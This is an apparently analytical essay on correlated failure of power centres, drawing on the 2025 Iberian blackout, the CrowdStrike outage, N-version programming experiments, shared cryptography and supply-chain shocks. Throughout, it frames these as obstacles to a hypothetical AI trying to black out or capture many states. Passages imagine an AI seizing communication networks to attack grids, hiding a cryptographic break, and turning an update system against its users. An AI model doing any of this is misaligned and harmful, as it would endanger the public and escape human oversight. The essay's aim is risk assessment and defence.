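The blackout cascaded because each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Both countries lost all the power they were using, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Portugal, where no generator had disconnected before 12:33:18, went from normal operation to a total blackout in about ten seconds because of a problem that began in Spain.

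Automatic systems disconnected customers as intended, but they were designed mainly for power shortages. Disconnecting customers helps when frequency is falling, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

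The panel investigating the 2025 Iberian blackout couldn't establish why most of the plants in the last wave disconnected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that some plant owners had no fault records and local grid companies had no production data for small rooftop solar systems.

### Why the rest of Europe stayed up

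The excessive voltage stayed mostly within Spain and Portugal because voltage is a local condition. The change in frequency spread across continental Europe, but protective devices on the lines to France detected that the two sides were falling out of step and disconnected the lines. This removed the last support Spain and Portugal had, but it kept the collapse from spreading. A small part of southwestern France lost power very briefly, and the rest of the continent had no significant disturbance.

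Earlier failures in continental Europe also did not spread across the whole synchronous area. In November 2006, a German operator switched off a line over a river so that a cruise ship could pass. The resulting disturbance cut power to more than 15 million customers for about two hours, but grid operators prevented a Europe-wide blackout. A synchronous area is therefore the upper limit on how far a disturbance could spread directly, and the actual spread is usually much smaller.

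Suppose Orland, Tavis and Merrow share a synchronous area, while three island states each have their own grid. If one disturbance could bring down the whole shared area, an attacker would have to succeed four times to black out all six states. If the lines around Merrow would disconnect in time to save it, the attacker would have to succeed five times. Treating all 32 countries on the continental European grid as one target would probably understate how many times an attacker would have to succeed.

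### How to restart a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Recovery from a total blackout, known as a black start, begins with stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones. Engineers use one of these to energize a nearby line and start a second station. They then reconnect customers in small groups, since adding too many at once would slow the generators and shut them down again. This produces a small working grid, or island. Once several islands are stable, engineers synchronize and connect them.

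A grid can also restart with power from a neighbor. An alternating-current line from France was working again 11 minutes after the blackout, and the link to Morocco within about half an hour. By 15:30, Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Several other attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to restore those regions from the areas around them. Portugal's first black-start station didn't start until 16:11. Portugal had fully restored its transmission grid by 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain by about 04:00, after nearly 16 hours.

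Spain's competition regulator called the recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had ever tested the whole restart procedure and that some of the power stations in the plan were unavailable when needed (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The ENTSO-E panel recommends testing black starts about every three years. Recovery would presumably have taken longer without working grids in France and Morocco, so simultaneous blackouts in several neighboring areas could last longer than separate ones.

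### Phones, trains and governments

Internet traffic fell to 17% of its normal level, and mobile networks in Portugal struggled to carry calls. All of Spain's trains stopped, and rescuers helped about 35,000 stranded passengers. Lisbon's airport closed for most of the afternoon and evening. Hospitals mostly kept working on backup generators. At least eight people may have died because of the blackout, some from generator fumes or candle fires.

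Communications failed even in places whose own electricity was unaffected. The Canary Islands have separate grids, but some of their phone services failed, and for several hours people could not reach the emergency services. Three villages in Greenland lost telecommunications for about six hours because their satellite connection relied on a cable through mainland Spain. Neither dependency would have appeared in a list of synchronous areas.

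Both governments continued to function during the blackout, though it lasted less than a day. Spain's parliament and the prime minister's office lost electricity, but the prime minister still convened the National Security Council. Portugal's cabinet met and declared an energy crisis, and extra police officers directed traffic. Spain's defense ministry and navy headquarters still had power cuts the next day, after the national grid was back.

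### A model of two networks that need each other

An electric grid depends on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2010) showed mathematically how this kind of mutual dependence could turn gradual decline into sudden collapse.

Their model has two networks with the same number of nodes, which might be power stations in one and communication sites in the other. Each node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails. It also fails if it is cut off from the largest connected group in its own network. The researchers remove some nodes at random, which makes their partners fail, then any nodes cut off from the largest group, then the partners of those, until no more nodes fail.

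Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, k the average number of links per node within each network, and S the share of all nodes still working at the end. If the links are random, then for large networks

one network alone: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

two networks that need each other: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working group. It is squared for two networks because both a node and its partner must be linked to their groups. The equations give these results when nodes have four links on average:

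| Nodes removed at random | Still working, one network | Still working, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily until about 75% of its nodes have been removed, but the paired networks collapse completely once about 38.6% have been removed. Just before that point, 31% of their nodes still work, so an observer might have little warning.

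### Why real grids don't behave like the model

On 28 September 2003, a power line carrying electricity from Switzerland to Italy arced to a tree and shut down. Its current moved to other lines and overloaded them, and the blackout that followed affected about 56 million people. Buldyrev and colleagues, who used the blackout as their motivating example, write that the loss of power stations disabled communication nodes, which caused more power stations to fail.

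The study they cite for this describes the feedback differently. In *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008) report that damaged communications impaired the system for managing the grid and made it harder to restore power. They do not say that this feedback caused the blackout to spread. The network they modeled was also an internet backbone for research institutions, not the grid's own control system. In Spain and Portugal, failures of voice communications also slowed the recovery. These cases are good evidence that mutual dependence can prolong a blackout, but weaker evidence that it causes one.

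Critics also object to how failures spread in the model. When a line fails in a real grid, its current moves to other paths according to the laws of electricity and may overload equipment hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, used 40 parts of the eastern US grid to test vulnerability measures based only on a grid's layout. In individual simulations, these measures were only mildly correlated with the size of the blackout. Some disturbances that barely affected the layout caused very large blackouts, so a grid can collapse abruptly without failures in a second network.

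Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested whether mutual dependence makes blackouts worse. They simulated the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, connected it to a communication network and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. They compared three versions:

- **Reliable backup power:** communication sites keep working during a blackout. More connections between the networks made the grid more robust.
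- **Unreliable backup power:** communication sites may fail when their local power does. More connections still helped.
- **No separation:** generators and customers lose power as soon as their communication site fails. More connections made the grid less robust.

The connections helped in the first two versions because controllers could see overloaded lines and reduce the load before more lines failed. Buldyrev and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit. Korkali and colleagues consider the third version unrealistic because engineers try to keep such failures from spreading between the networks. But *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) finds that mutual dependence can cause cascades, and proposes limiting them by redistributing power.

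The risk that two interdependent services will collapse together therefore depends mostly on whether each can run for a while without the other. All these simulations involve random or accidental failures. An AI that took over the communication network could use the controls that normally stop a cascade to attack the grid, and none of the three versions included this possibility.

### Could several synchronous areas fail at once?

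Premise 2 is that one actor could disable a shared dependency for all its users at once. Evidence from within a synchronous area supports this, since one sequence of failures blacked out two countries in about 90 seconds. But that blackout, like the Microsoft outage, was an accident with many contributing causes.

The premise has much less support across synchronous areas. No known event has blacked out several large areas at once. Chile, Spain and Portugal, and Brazil all had major blackouts in 2025, but they happened months apart and had different causes. Chile's began with faulty protection systems and Brazil's with a substation fire.

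A shared design flaw is the most plausible way for one cause to affect several areas. The Iberian blackout is a small example of how this might work. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose. The systems had many different owners but reacted in much the same way. Identical devices in Texas or India would not have disconnected, because the voltage there was normal. A worldwide blackout would require both a trigger in many areas at once and a flawed product that much of each grid relied on.

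Without such a flaw, an AI would need to succeed separately in each area. If it had an even chance in each of the 18 large areas and the outcomes were independent, it would black out all of them about once in 260,000 attempts. It would also have to black them out at nearly the same time. If every grid recovered as quickly as Spain's, the first to fail would be running again within a day, and operators elsewhere would have been warned. Physical damage could give the AI more time, especially if it destroyed large transformers, which are slow to replace.

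## Common software and shared cryptography

Grid operators on different continents share no running equipment, but they may use the same operating system, security product and encryption. Anyone who finds a flaw in one owner's copy of a program has found it in every owner's copy. The owners are still separate targets in most other respects, because an attacker has to reach each one's machines, and owners differ in how they set up, watch and repair them. A common program therefore lowers the effective number of centers most when the flaw is hard to find and the machines are easy to reach.

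### The 2003 case against a single operating system

In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the operating software that American consumers bought. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this put whole societies at risk. Spare computers don't protect against an attack on a flaw if they have the same flaw. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda cascaded quickly from one Windows machine to the next because each new machine was likely to run the same software as the last.

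The seven specialists proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or critical industry, so that a flaw in one system would leave at least half of them unaffected. The trade association that published their report had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case. Much of the report concerns Microsoft's market power, but the argument about shared flaws doesn't depend on that.

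Critics replied that diversity is expensive. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith points out that an airline standardizes its fleet, even though a design defect could ground every plane of one type, because each extra type needs its own parts and training.

Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later wrote in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that uniformity was still dangerous but that the original argument had overstated the danger. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and updates. He added that two operating systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be less secure because an attacker can get in through its weakest part.

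That last objection applies to a single network, where an attacker may need only one way in. The odds are different if the attacker has to defeat several centers. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given operating system. If Orland and Tavis use the same system, the AI has a 10% chance of getting into both. If they use different systems and the flaws are independent, it has a 19% chance of getting into at least one but only a 1% chance of getting into both. Mixing systems within Orland's government may therefore make Orland easier to break into, but using a different system from Tavis makes it less likely that the AI gets into both.

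The US Air Force faced the same choice when it decided to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that advised the Air Force to go ahead. The workshop's experts believed that most attacks exploited badly configured machines, and that specialists could get one standard configuration right. They expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the software itself, a threat that uniformity makes worse.

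Their remedy was to vary the copies automatically, for example by changing where each one keeps its data in memory. An attack that works on one copy will then usually crash the next one instead of taking it over. For most users a crash is better than a takeover, but it may not be much better for an armed force in the middle of a battle.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best-known recent failure of common software involved no attacker. It came from Falcon, a security product that the American company CrowdStrike sells to watch computers for signs of intrusion. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends every copy small files that describe new attack techniques.

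CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of Falcon released that February. For one type of check, the files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. This caused no problems for five months because every file accepted anything in the twenty-first position. On 19 July, a new file required the program to examine that position. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 values.

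A shared design and a shared instance both caused this failure. The flaw was in every recent copy of CrowdStrike's Windows software, but it did no harm until the company's distribution system sent out the file that triggered it, which reached customers around the world at about the same time. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, and its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* says machines that came online afterward were safe.

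Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The effects were broad despite this small share, because CrowdStrike's customers included many organizations that run critical services. Apple computers and those running the Linux operating system didn't use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*.

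China was largely spared too because Chinese companies hardly use CrowdStrike, even though Windows is more common there than elsewhere. NBC Chicago's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage* (2024) reports that Windows had about 87% of the country's personal computer shipments in 2023, compared with 79% for the rest of the world in early 2024. Grouping countries by operating system alone would have wrongly put China with the United States for this failure.

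Recovery was slow for some owners because crashed machines couldn't simply download the corrected file, and someone had to work on each one directly. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759. About 58% of the services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The disrupted services included fetal monitors and access to patients' medical images. The internet scans can't show whether staff found a way to keep working, or prove that CrowdStrike caused every disruption. Still, the researchers counted 128 failures of record-sharing connections that day, compared with about six on a normal day.

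By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again. The cloud companies could repair their own servers within a day or so, but CrowdStrike had to leave much of the work to its customers. The customers could work in parallel, but each needed technicians who could get to the machines.

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to accept them. Staging weakens premise 2, that one actor could strike all users at about the same time, because the first victims warn everyone else. It also delays protection against new attacks for the last customers. Someone who had captured the supplier might skip the stages, so delays that customers control are safer.

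### An experiment with 27 programmers

Each center could avoid the risks of common software by writing its own, but only if different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers gave all 27 programs the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it got any of 241 yes-or-no answers wrong.

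The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced fewer than one such input.

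About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The common faults turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. One of the most experienced programmers made several of the same mistakes as others.

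A theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how people who never communicate can fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and q the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then

q² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that each program has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program fails on one input in a thousand. Independent programs would both fail on one in a million, but these both fail on one in ten thousand.

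*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later refinement of the theory. If two teams work so differently that they find different inputs hard, their programs could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop found some pairs of faults that behaved this way in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Deliberately having teams use different methods may therefore prevent more joint failures than just keeping the programmers apart.

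### Why voting still helped

Engineers often run three programs and accept the answer that at least two agree on. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three failed on 0.004%. Grouping reduced the failure rate by a factor of a little under twenty, but would have reduced it by a factor of more than six hundred if the programs had failed independently.

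In their results, both programs in a pair failed on an average of about 13 inputs in a million. By the definition of effective number used for centers of power, two programs therefore counted as just over one and a half independent ones.

Critics objected that the programmers were students and that a stricter development process would have prevented the common faults. But a NASA experiment with 20 programs and a more formal process also found that the programs did not fail independently. Estimates of the improvement from voting in that experiment range from fourfold (Bishop) to thirtyfold (Knight and Leveson). Bishop suspects that the missile problem was close to a worst case, because its logic hides many errors and then exposes them in several programs at once. A later experiment with aircraft software found a thirteenfold improvement, not counting the voting system's ability to correct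 errors as it ran.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI systems. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. They then ran those 48 on a million new inputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if their failures had been independent. The other 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different companies' tools or used different languages.

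One geometrical mistake caused most of this. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them when they lie almost in a line. The mistake remained when the code was translated into another programming language.

The programs failed together about four times as often as chance would predict, compared with ten times in 1986. This doesn't show that AI programmers are more independent, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among programs in the same language, joint failures were about 17 to 155 times as frequent as chance would predict.

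Voting helped here too. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the same poor program, without which single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting was much better at overruling one bad program than at correcting a mistake that many programs shared.

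### Random inputs and deliberate attacks

Both experiments used random inputs, but an attacker would choose them. A flaw triggered by only two in a million random inputs is as useful as a common one to an attacker who knows which inputs trigger it. The number of programs that a single input defeats therefore matters more. In the 1986 experiment, no input defeated more than eight programs. An attacker who knew every result would have needed at least three different inputs to make all 21 imperfect programs fail, and none of the million inputs tested made the other six fail.

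The programs were also tiny, with at most about a thousand lines each, while a government's systems may have many millions and rely on the same free components as everyone else's. Separately written national systems would therefore probably count as more than one independent system but fewer than the actual number of systems, and neither experiment shows where in that range they would fall.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

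By mid-November 2026, the world's public records listed more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

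Many of these flaws probably existed for years before AI systems found them, so the doubling doesn't necessarily mean that software has become twice as bad. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. But if that share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The total is a poor measure of how many flaws could affect several centers at once. To do that, a flaw would have to be serious and in a widely used product that an attacker could reach in many places.

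Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began giving selected organizations a model with unusual hacking ability so they could secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, though some maintainers may have received the reports only recently.

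A software fix protects a computer only after its owner installs it. When the Slammer worm struck, a fix for the flaw it used had been available for six months. Geer and colleagues noted that operators of critical infrastructure were among the most reluctant to install updates, because they couldn't risk one breaking something. Some of the most important power centers may therefore stay vulnerable to a known flaw longer than ordinary households do.

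### Encryption is shared even more widely than software

Two governments can use different computers, operating systems and programs and still depend on the same mathematics. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met agree on a secret key and check each other's signatures. Banks and ministries use it to protect messages, and computers use it to check that an update comes from the software's maker. Only a few methods are common, because both ends of a connection have to use the same one. Schneier observes of internet standards in general that anyone too different from everyone else couldn't be on the internet at all.

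Anyone who knew how to break one of these cryptographic methods could read messages or forge signatures while every system appeared normal, which is closer to capture than to an outage. Programmers couldn't fix the problem by correcting the code, because the code would be doing what its designers intended, so every user would have to change to a different method.

Many governments are already replacing the older cryptographic methods, because a large enough quantum computer could break them. The main American replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on graph paper but, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow in hundreds of dimensions.

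On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that one of its internal models had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack that would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems much faster than before. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the American agency that sets them, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

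A separate warning that week concerned encryption now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to the new methods because of unpublished discoveries, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's papers. Outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are until someone publishes them.

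Governments therefore have to choose between older methods that carry a warning they may not be able to examine and newer ones against which known attacks will probably improve. They can reduce the risk by using an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The cut set then contains two necessary victories instead of one, but they wouldn't be fully independent, because an AI good enough at mathematics to break one method might also break the other.

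Shared cryptography fits premise 1 at least as well as any other dependency, since nearly every center with an internet connection uses the same few methods. Premise 2 is unproven here. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to break the main methods everywhere. An AI that found one might keep it secret, so the lack of a published attack is weaker evidence than it would be if only human mathematicians were looking. Even with such an attack, reading a government's messages wouldn't by itself stop it from governing. Forged orders or updates could do more damage, but armed forces can also hand out secret keys in person, which doesn't require public-key cryptography.

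### Will AI make software more alike?

The programs in the 2026 experiment shared mistakes across companies and languages, which supports the concern that AI-written code will make systems more alike. But AI also weakens Aucsmith's objection about cost. Three researchers had AI systems write 48 versions of the same program, and paying 48 teams to do that would once have been too expensive to justify for most purposes.

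Which effect is stronger will depend largely on what buyers ask for. A company that wants working software has little reason to pay for a second version, and testing and maintaining several versions costs money even when writing them is cheap. Without a requirement to diversify, code seems likely to become more uniform. Governments could require separate versions for a few critical functions. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that governments should choose these versions by testing which ones fail on different inputs, since different company names or programming languages would be a poor guide.

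Programs that look different can still share a weakness if the same AI model wrote them. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that compromising the data, models or update channels behind AI systems can create common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations. For example, if one model wrote the tax software for both Orland and Tavis, someone who had tampered with the model might have planted a weakness in both programs.

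### Could AI defenders fix a flaw for everyone at once?

Uniform software is easier to repair as well as to attack. One fix works for everyone who runs the same program, whereas a thousand different programs might need a thousand fixes. An AI that found a flaw before attackers did could in principle protect every user within hours. Defenders also have some advantages over an outside attacker, including access to private source code and official update channels.

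At present, the slow steps come after a flaw is discovered. Maintainers have to confirm it and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and owners have to install the fix. AI could speed up the writing and testing considerably. It can help less when a hospital can't take a machine out of service or a device's maker has gone out of business.

A system that can correct every copy within an hour can also damage them all that quickly, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. If an AI running that system turned against its users, or a hostile AI captured it, the AI would already have the access that owners had granted to all of their machines. Releasing corrections in stages, with people or a separately built system approving each one, would reduce that danger but cause some delay.

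## Globalized supply chains

Many centers of power buy their transformers, chips, fuel and medicines from the same few producers. If those producers stop, little changes on the first day, because existing machines keep running and there is still fuel in the tanks. Shortages appear later, when the fuel runs out or when machines break and nobody can replace them. Replacing a burned-out transformer requires someone to build another, whereas a company can copy a software fix as many times as it needs.

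A shared source of supply can therefore make other failures last longer. After a fire in a data center, the owner can usually buy new servers within months. If nobody had servers to sell, the same fire could cause an outage lasting years.

### How long a stock lasts

How well a center copes depends on its stock, its consumption rate and the lead time, which is the wait between ordering goods and receiving them. If a center has a stock S, uses c a day and still receives s a day, the stock lasts

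S / (c − s) days

Suppose Orland has no refinery, burns 10,000 barrels of diesel a day and stores 600,000 barrels, enough for 60 days. Once shipments resume after an interruption, the first tanker needs ten days to arrive. If a war stops shipments for 45 days, Orland goes 55 days without a delivery and still has 50,000 barrels when the tanker docks. If the war stops them for 120 days, Orland has to manage for 130 days, and the outcome depends on what it does:

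| Orland's response | Tanks run dry | Days without diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | Day 60 | 70 |
| Halves its use after 30 days | Day 90 | 40 |
| Halves its use at once | Day 120 | 10 |
| Halves its use at once and brings in 1,000 barrels a day by rail | Never | 0 |

Machines need a different calculation, because a center replaces them only when they fail. Suppose Tavis has 200 large transformers and two fail in an average year. With a lead time of one year, Tavis is usually waiting for two replacements. With a lead time of three years, it is usually waiting for six, so it needs about six spares to cover ordinary failures. If a disaster then destroys 20 transformers in a day, the six spares leave 14 sites without a replacement, and those sites may wait three years.

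### Fuel and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The largest recent test of a shared source of supply began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By mid-March, exports through the strait were below 10% of their earlier level, according to the International Energy Agency. Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reports that more than 4 billion people live in countries that rely on the strait for over 30% of their oil.

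IEA members had over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government orders. Together, these stocks equaled about 90 days of the oil that had passed through the strait before the war, roughly 20 million barrels a day, but they could not be delivered that fast. An oil executive quoted in Reuters' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026) estimated that government and commercial stocks together could supply 4 to 6 million barrels a day at best, against a crude oil deficit of 5 to 8 million. In March the members agreed to release 400 million barrels, but in June about half of that had yet to reach the market.

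The stocks have lasted much longer than 90 days because they had to cover only part of the loss. From March to September, world output averaged about 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) puts the fall in observed stocks at 2.7 million barrels a day from the end of February to the end of July, roughly a third of that shortfall. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had already limited the loss by sending some exports to ports outside the strait, and producers in the Americas pumped more. Most of the remaining gap closed because people used less oil. An IEA official quoted in BIC Magazine's *IEA forecasts chance of critically low stockpiles before peak summer demand* said that the biggest adjustment had been in demand. High prices force some buyers to go without, usually those in poorer countries first.

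Oil supply overtook demand in October for the first time since the war began, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). Gulf exports were still 26% below their prewar level, and attacks on tankers continued. Some tankers got through by switching off their tracking signals. The recovery had taken eight months. A ceasefire partly reopened the strait in June, but renewed fighting effectively closed it again in July.

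Crude oil also recovered sooner than the fuels that trucks, ships and armies burn. Gulf exports of refined products remained at about half their prewar level, and attacks on Russian refineries made diesel even scarcer. Libnanews' *Oil* reports that diesel in Europe cost 77% more than before the war and that the world's onshore oil stocks were at their lowest since at least 2016. The world would therefore have less stored oil to draw on if supplies were interrupted again.

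Producing oil protected countries less than one might expect. The United States raised output, but diesel prices there still reached record levels because American refiners sell into a world market. A producing country can keep its fuel at home by restricting exports, which protects fuel supplies for its army and hospitals but worsens the shortage in other countries.

### Large power transformers

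Oil from one country can usually replace oil from another after some adjustment at the refinery. Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, are much harder to swap. The biggest weigh about 400 tons. *Innovation for the transformer supply chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that manufacturers build an average of only about 1.3 of each design, so a spare from one site often won't suit another.

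Transformer lead times have grown quickly. American buyers waited around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a US government advisory council. By May 2026 the wait was as long as four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair, gives four to five years for large transformers in Europe and about one year in Asia.

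Asia's shorter wait doesn't help other regions much, because demand in China and India takes up most of the capacity there. Europe makes more large transformers than it needs and supplies about 40% of American imports, so a long interruption at European factories would slow repairs on both continents. The United States has a few manufacturers, but they depend heavily on imported special steel for transformer cores. Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia is due to open in 2028.

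These waits probably overstate how long an emergency replacement would take. Much of the increase between 2021 and 2024 must be time spent waiting for a factory slot or materials, since transformers didn't become twice as hard to build. A government could order a factory to serve a blacked-out city first, which would work for a handful of sites. But if several countries lost a hundred transformers each, they would compete for the same slots, and prioritizing one country would delay others. POWER also reports that some brokers deny there is a real shortage and blame buyers for searching too narrowly. If they are right, some replacements are available sooner than the averages suggest.

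Stockpiling has worked for simpler equipment. American utilities stocked up on small pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, and lead times for new ones then eased, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. A common design that fits many sites would make each spare large transformer far more useful.

### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

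Advanced chips come from fewer places than any other product discussed here. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used for AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Dutch company ASML is the only source of the machines that print the finest patterns on such chips, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor nationalism and the global chip supply chain*.

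TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest manufacturing generation, 2-nanometer, in early 2026, before TSMC did. But factories for the most advanced chips were already short of capacity, so the two couldn't have taken over most of TSMC's orders. Like TSMC, they also buy their machines from ASML. A state that orders chips from all three companies is therefore less exposed to an earthquake in Taiwan, but it still depends on ASML to deliver machines and parts.

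Political rivals also share ASML as a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025 went to China, 25% to South Korea, 22% to Taiwan and 12% to the United States. The Chinese orders were for less advanced production, because export controls restrict what China can buy.

New chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020, and mass production began there in late 2024. The market research firm TrendForce expects the second, which will make a more advanced generation of chips, to start production in the second half of 2027. TSMC now plans ten factories at the site, but the Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future.

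Most users' main reserve in a chip shortage is the chips they already have. If 5% of a government's servers failed each year and it could buy no replacements, it would still have about 90% of them after two years and 77% after five. It could also keep important work going by shutting down less important work. A shortage would first hurt users who were expanding their computing capacity, including an AI that needed more hardware.

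### Medicines, magnets and very cheap chips

Hospitals have much less time. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals. The bags are bulky, so hospitals had few to spare. Many began rationing within days, and some postponed operations. Baxter brought in fluid from its factories abroad and restarted its first production line after about five weeks, but hospitals had to conserve supplies for months.

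As a domestic source, the Baxter factory protected American hospitals from foreign export bans but not from a flood in one valley. Other countries are exposed to such bans because they buy many of their generic medicines from India, whose manufacturers buy many of their ingredients from China.

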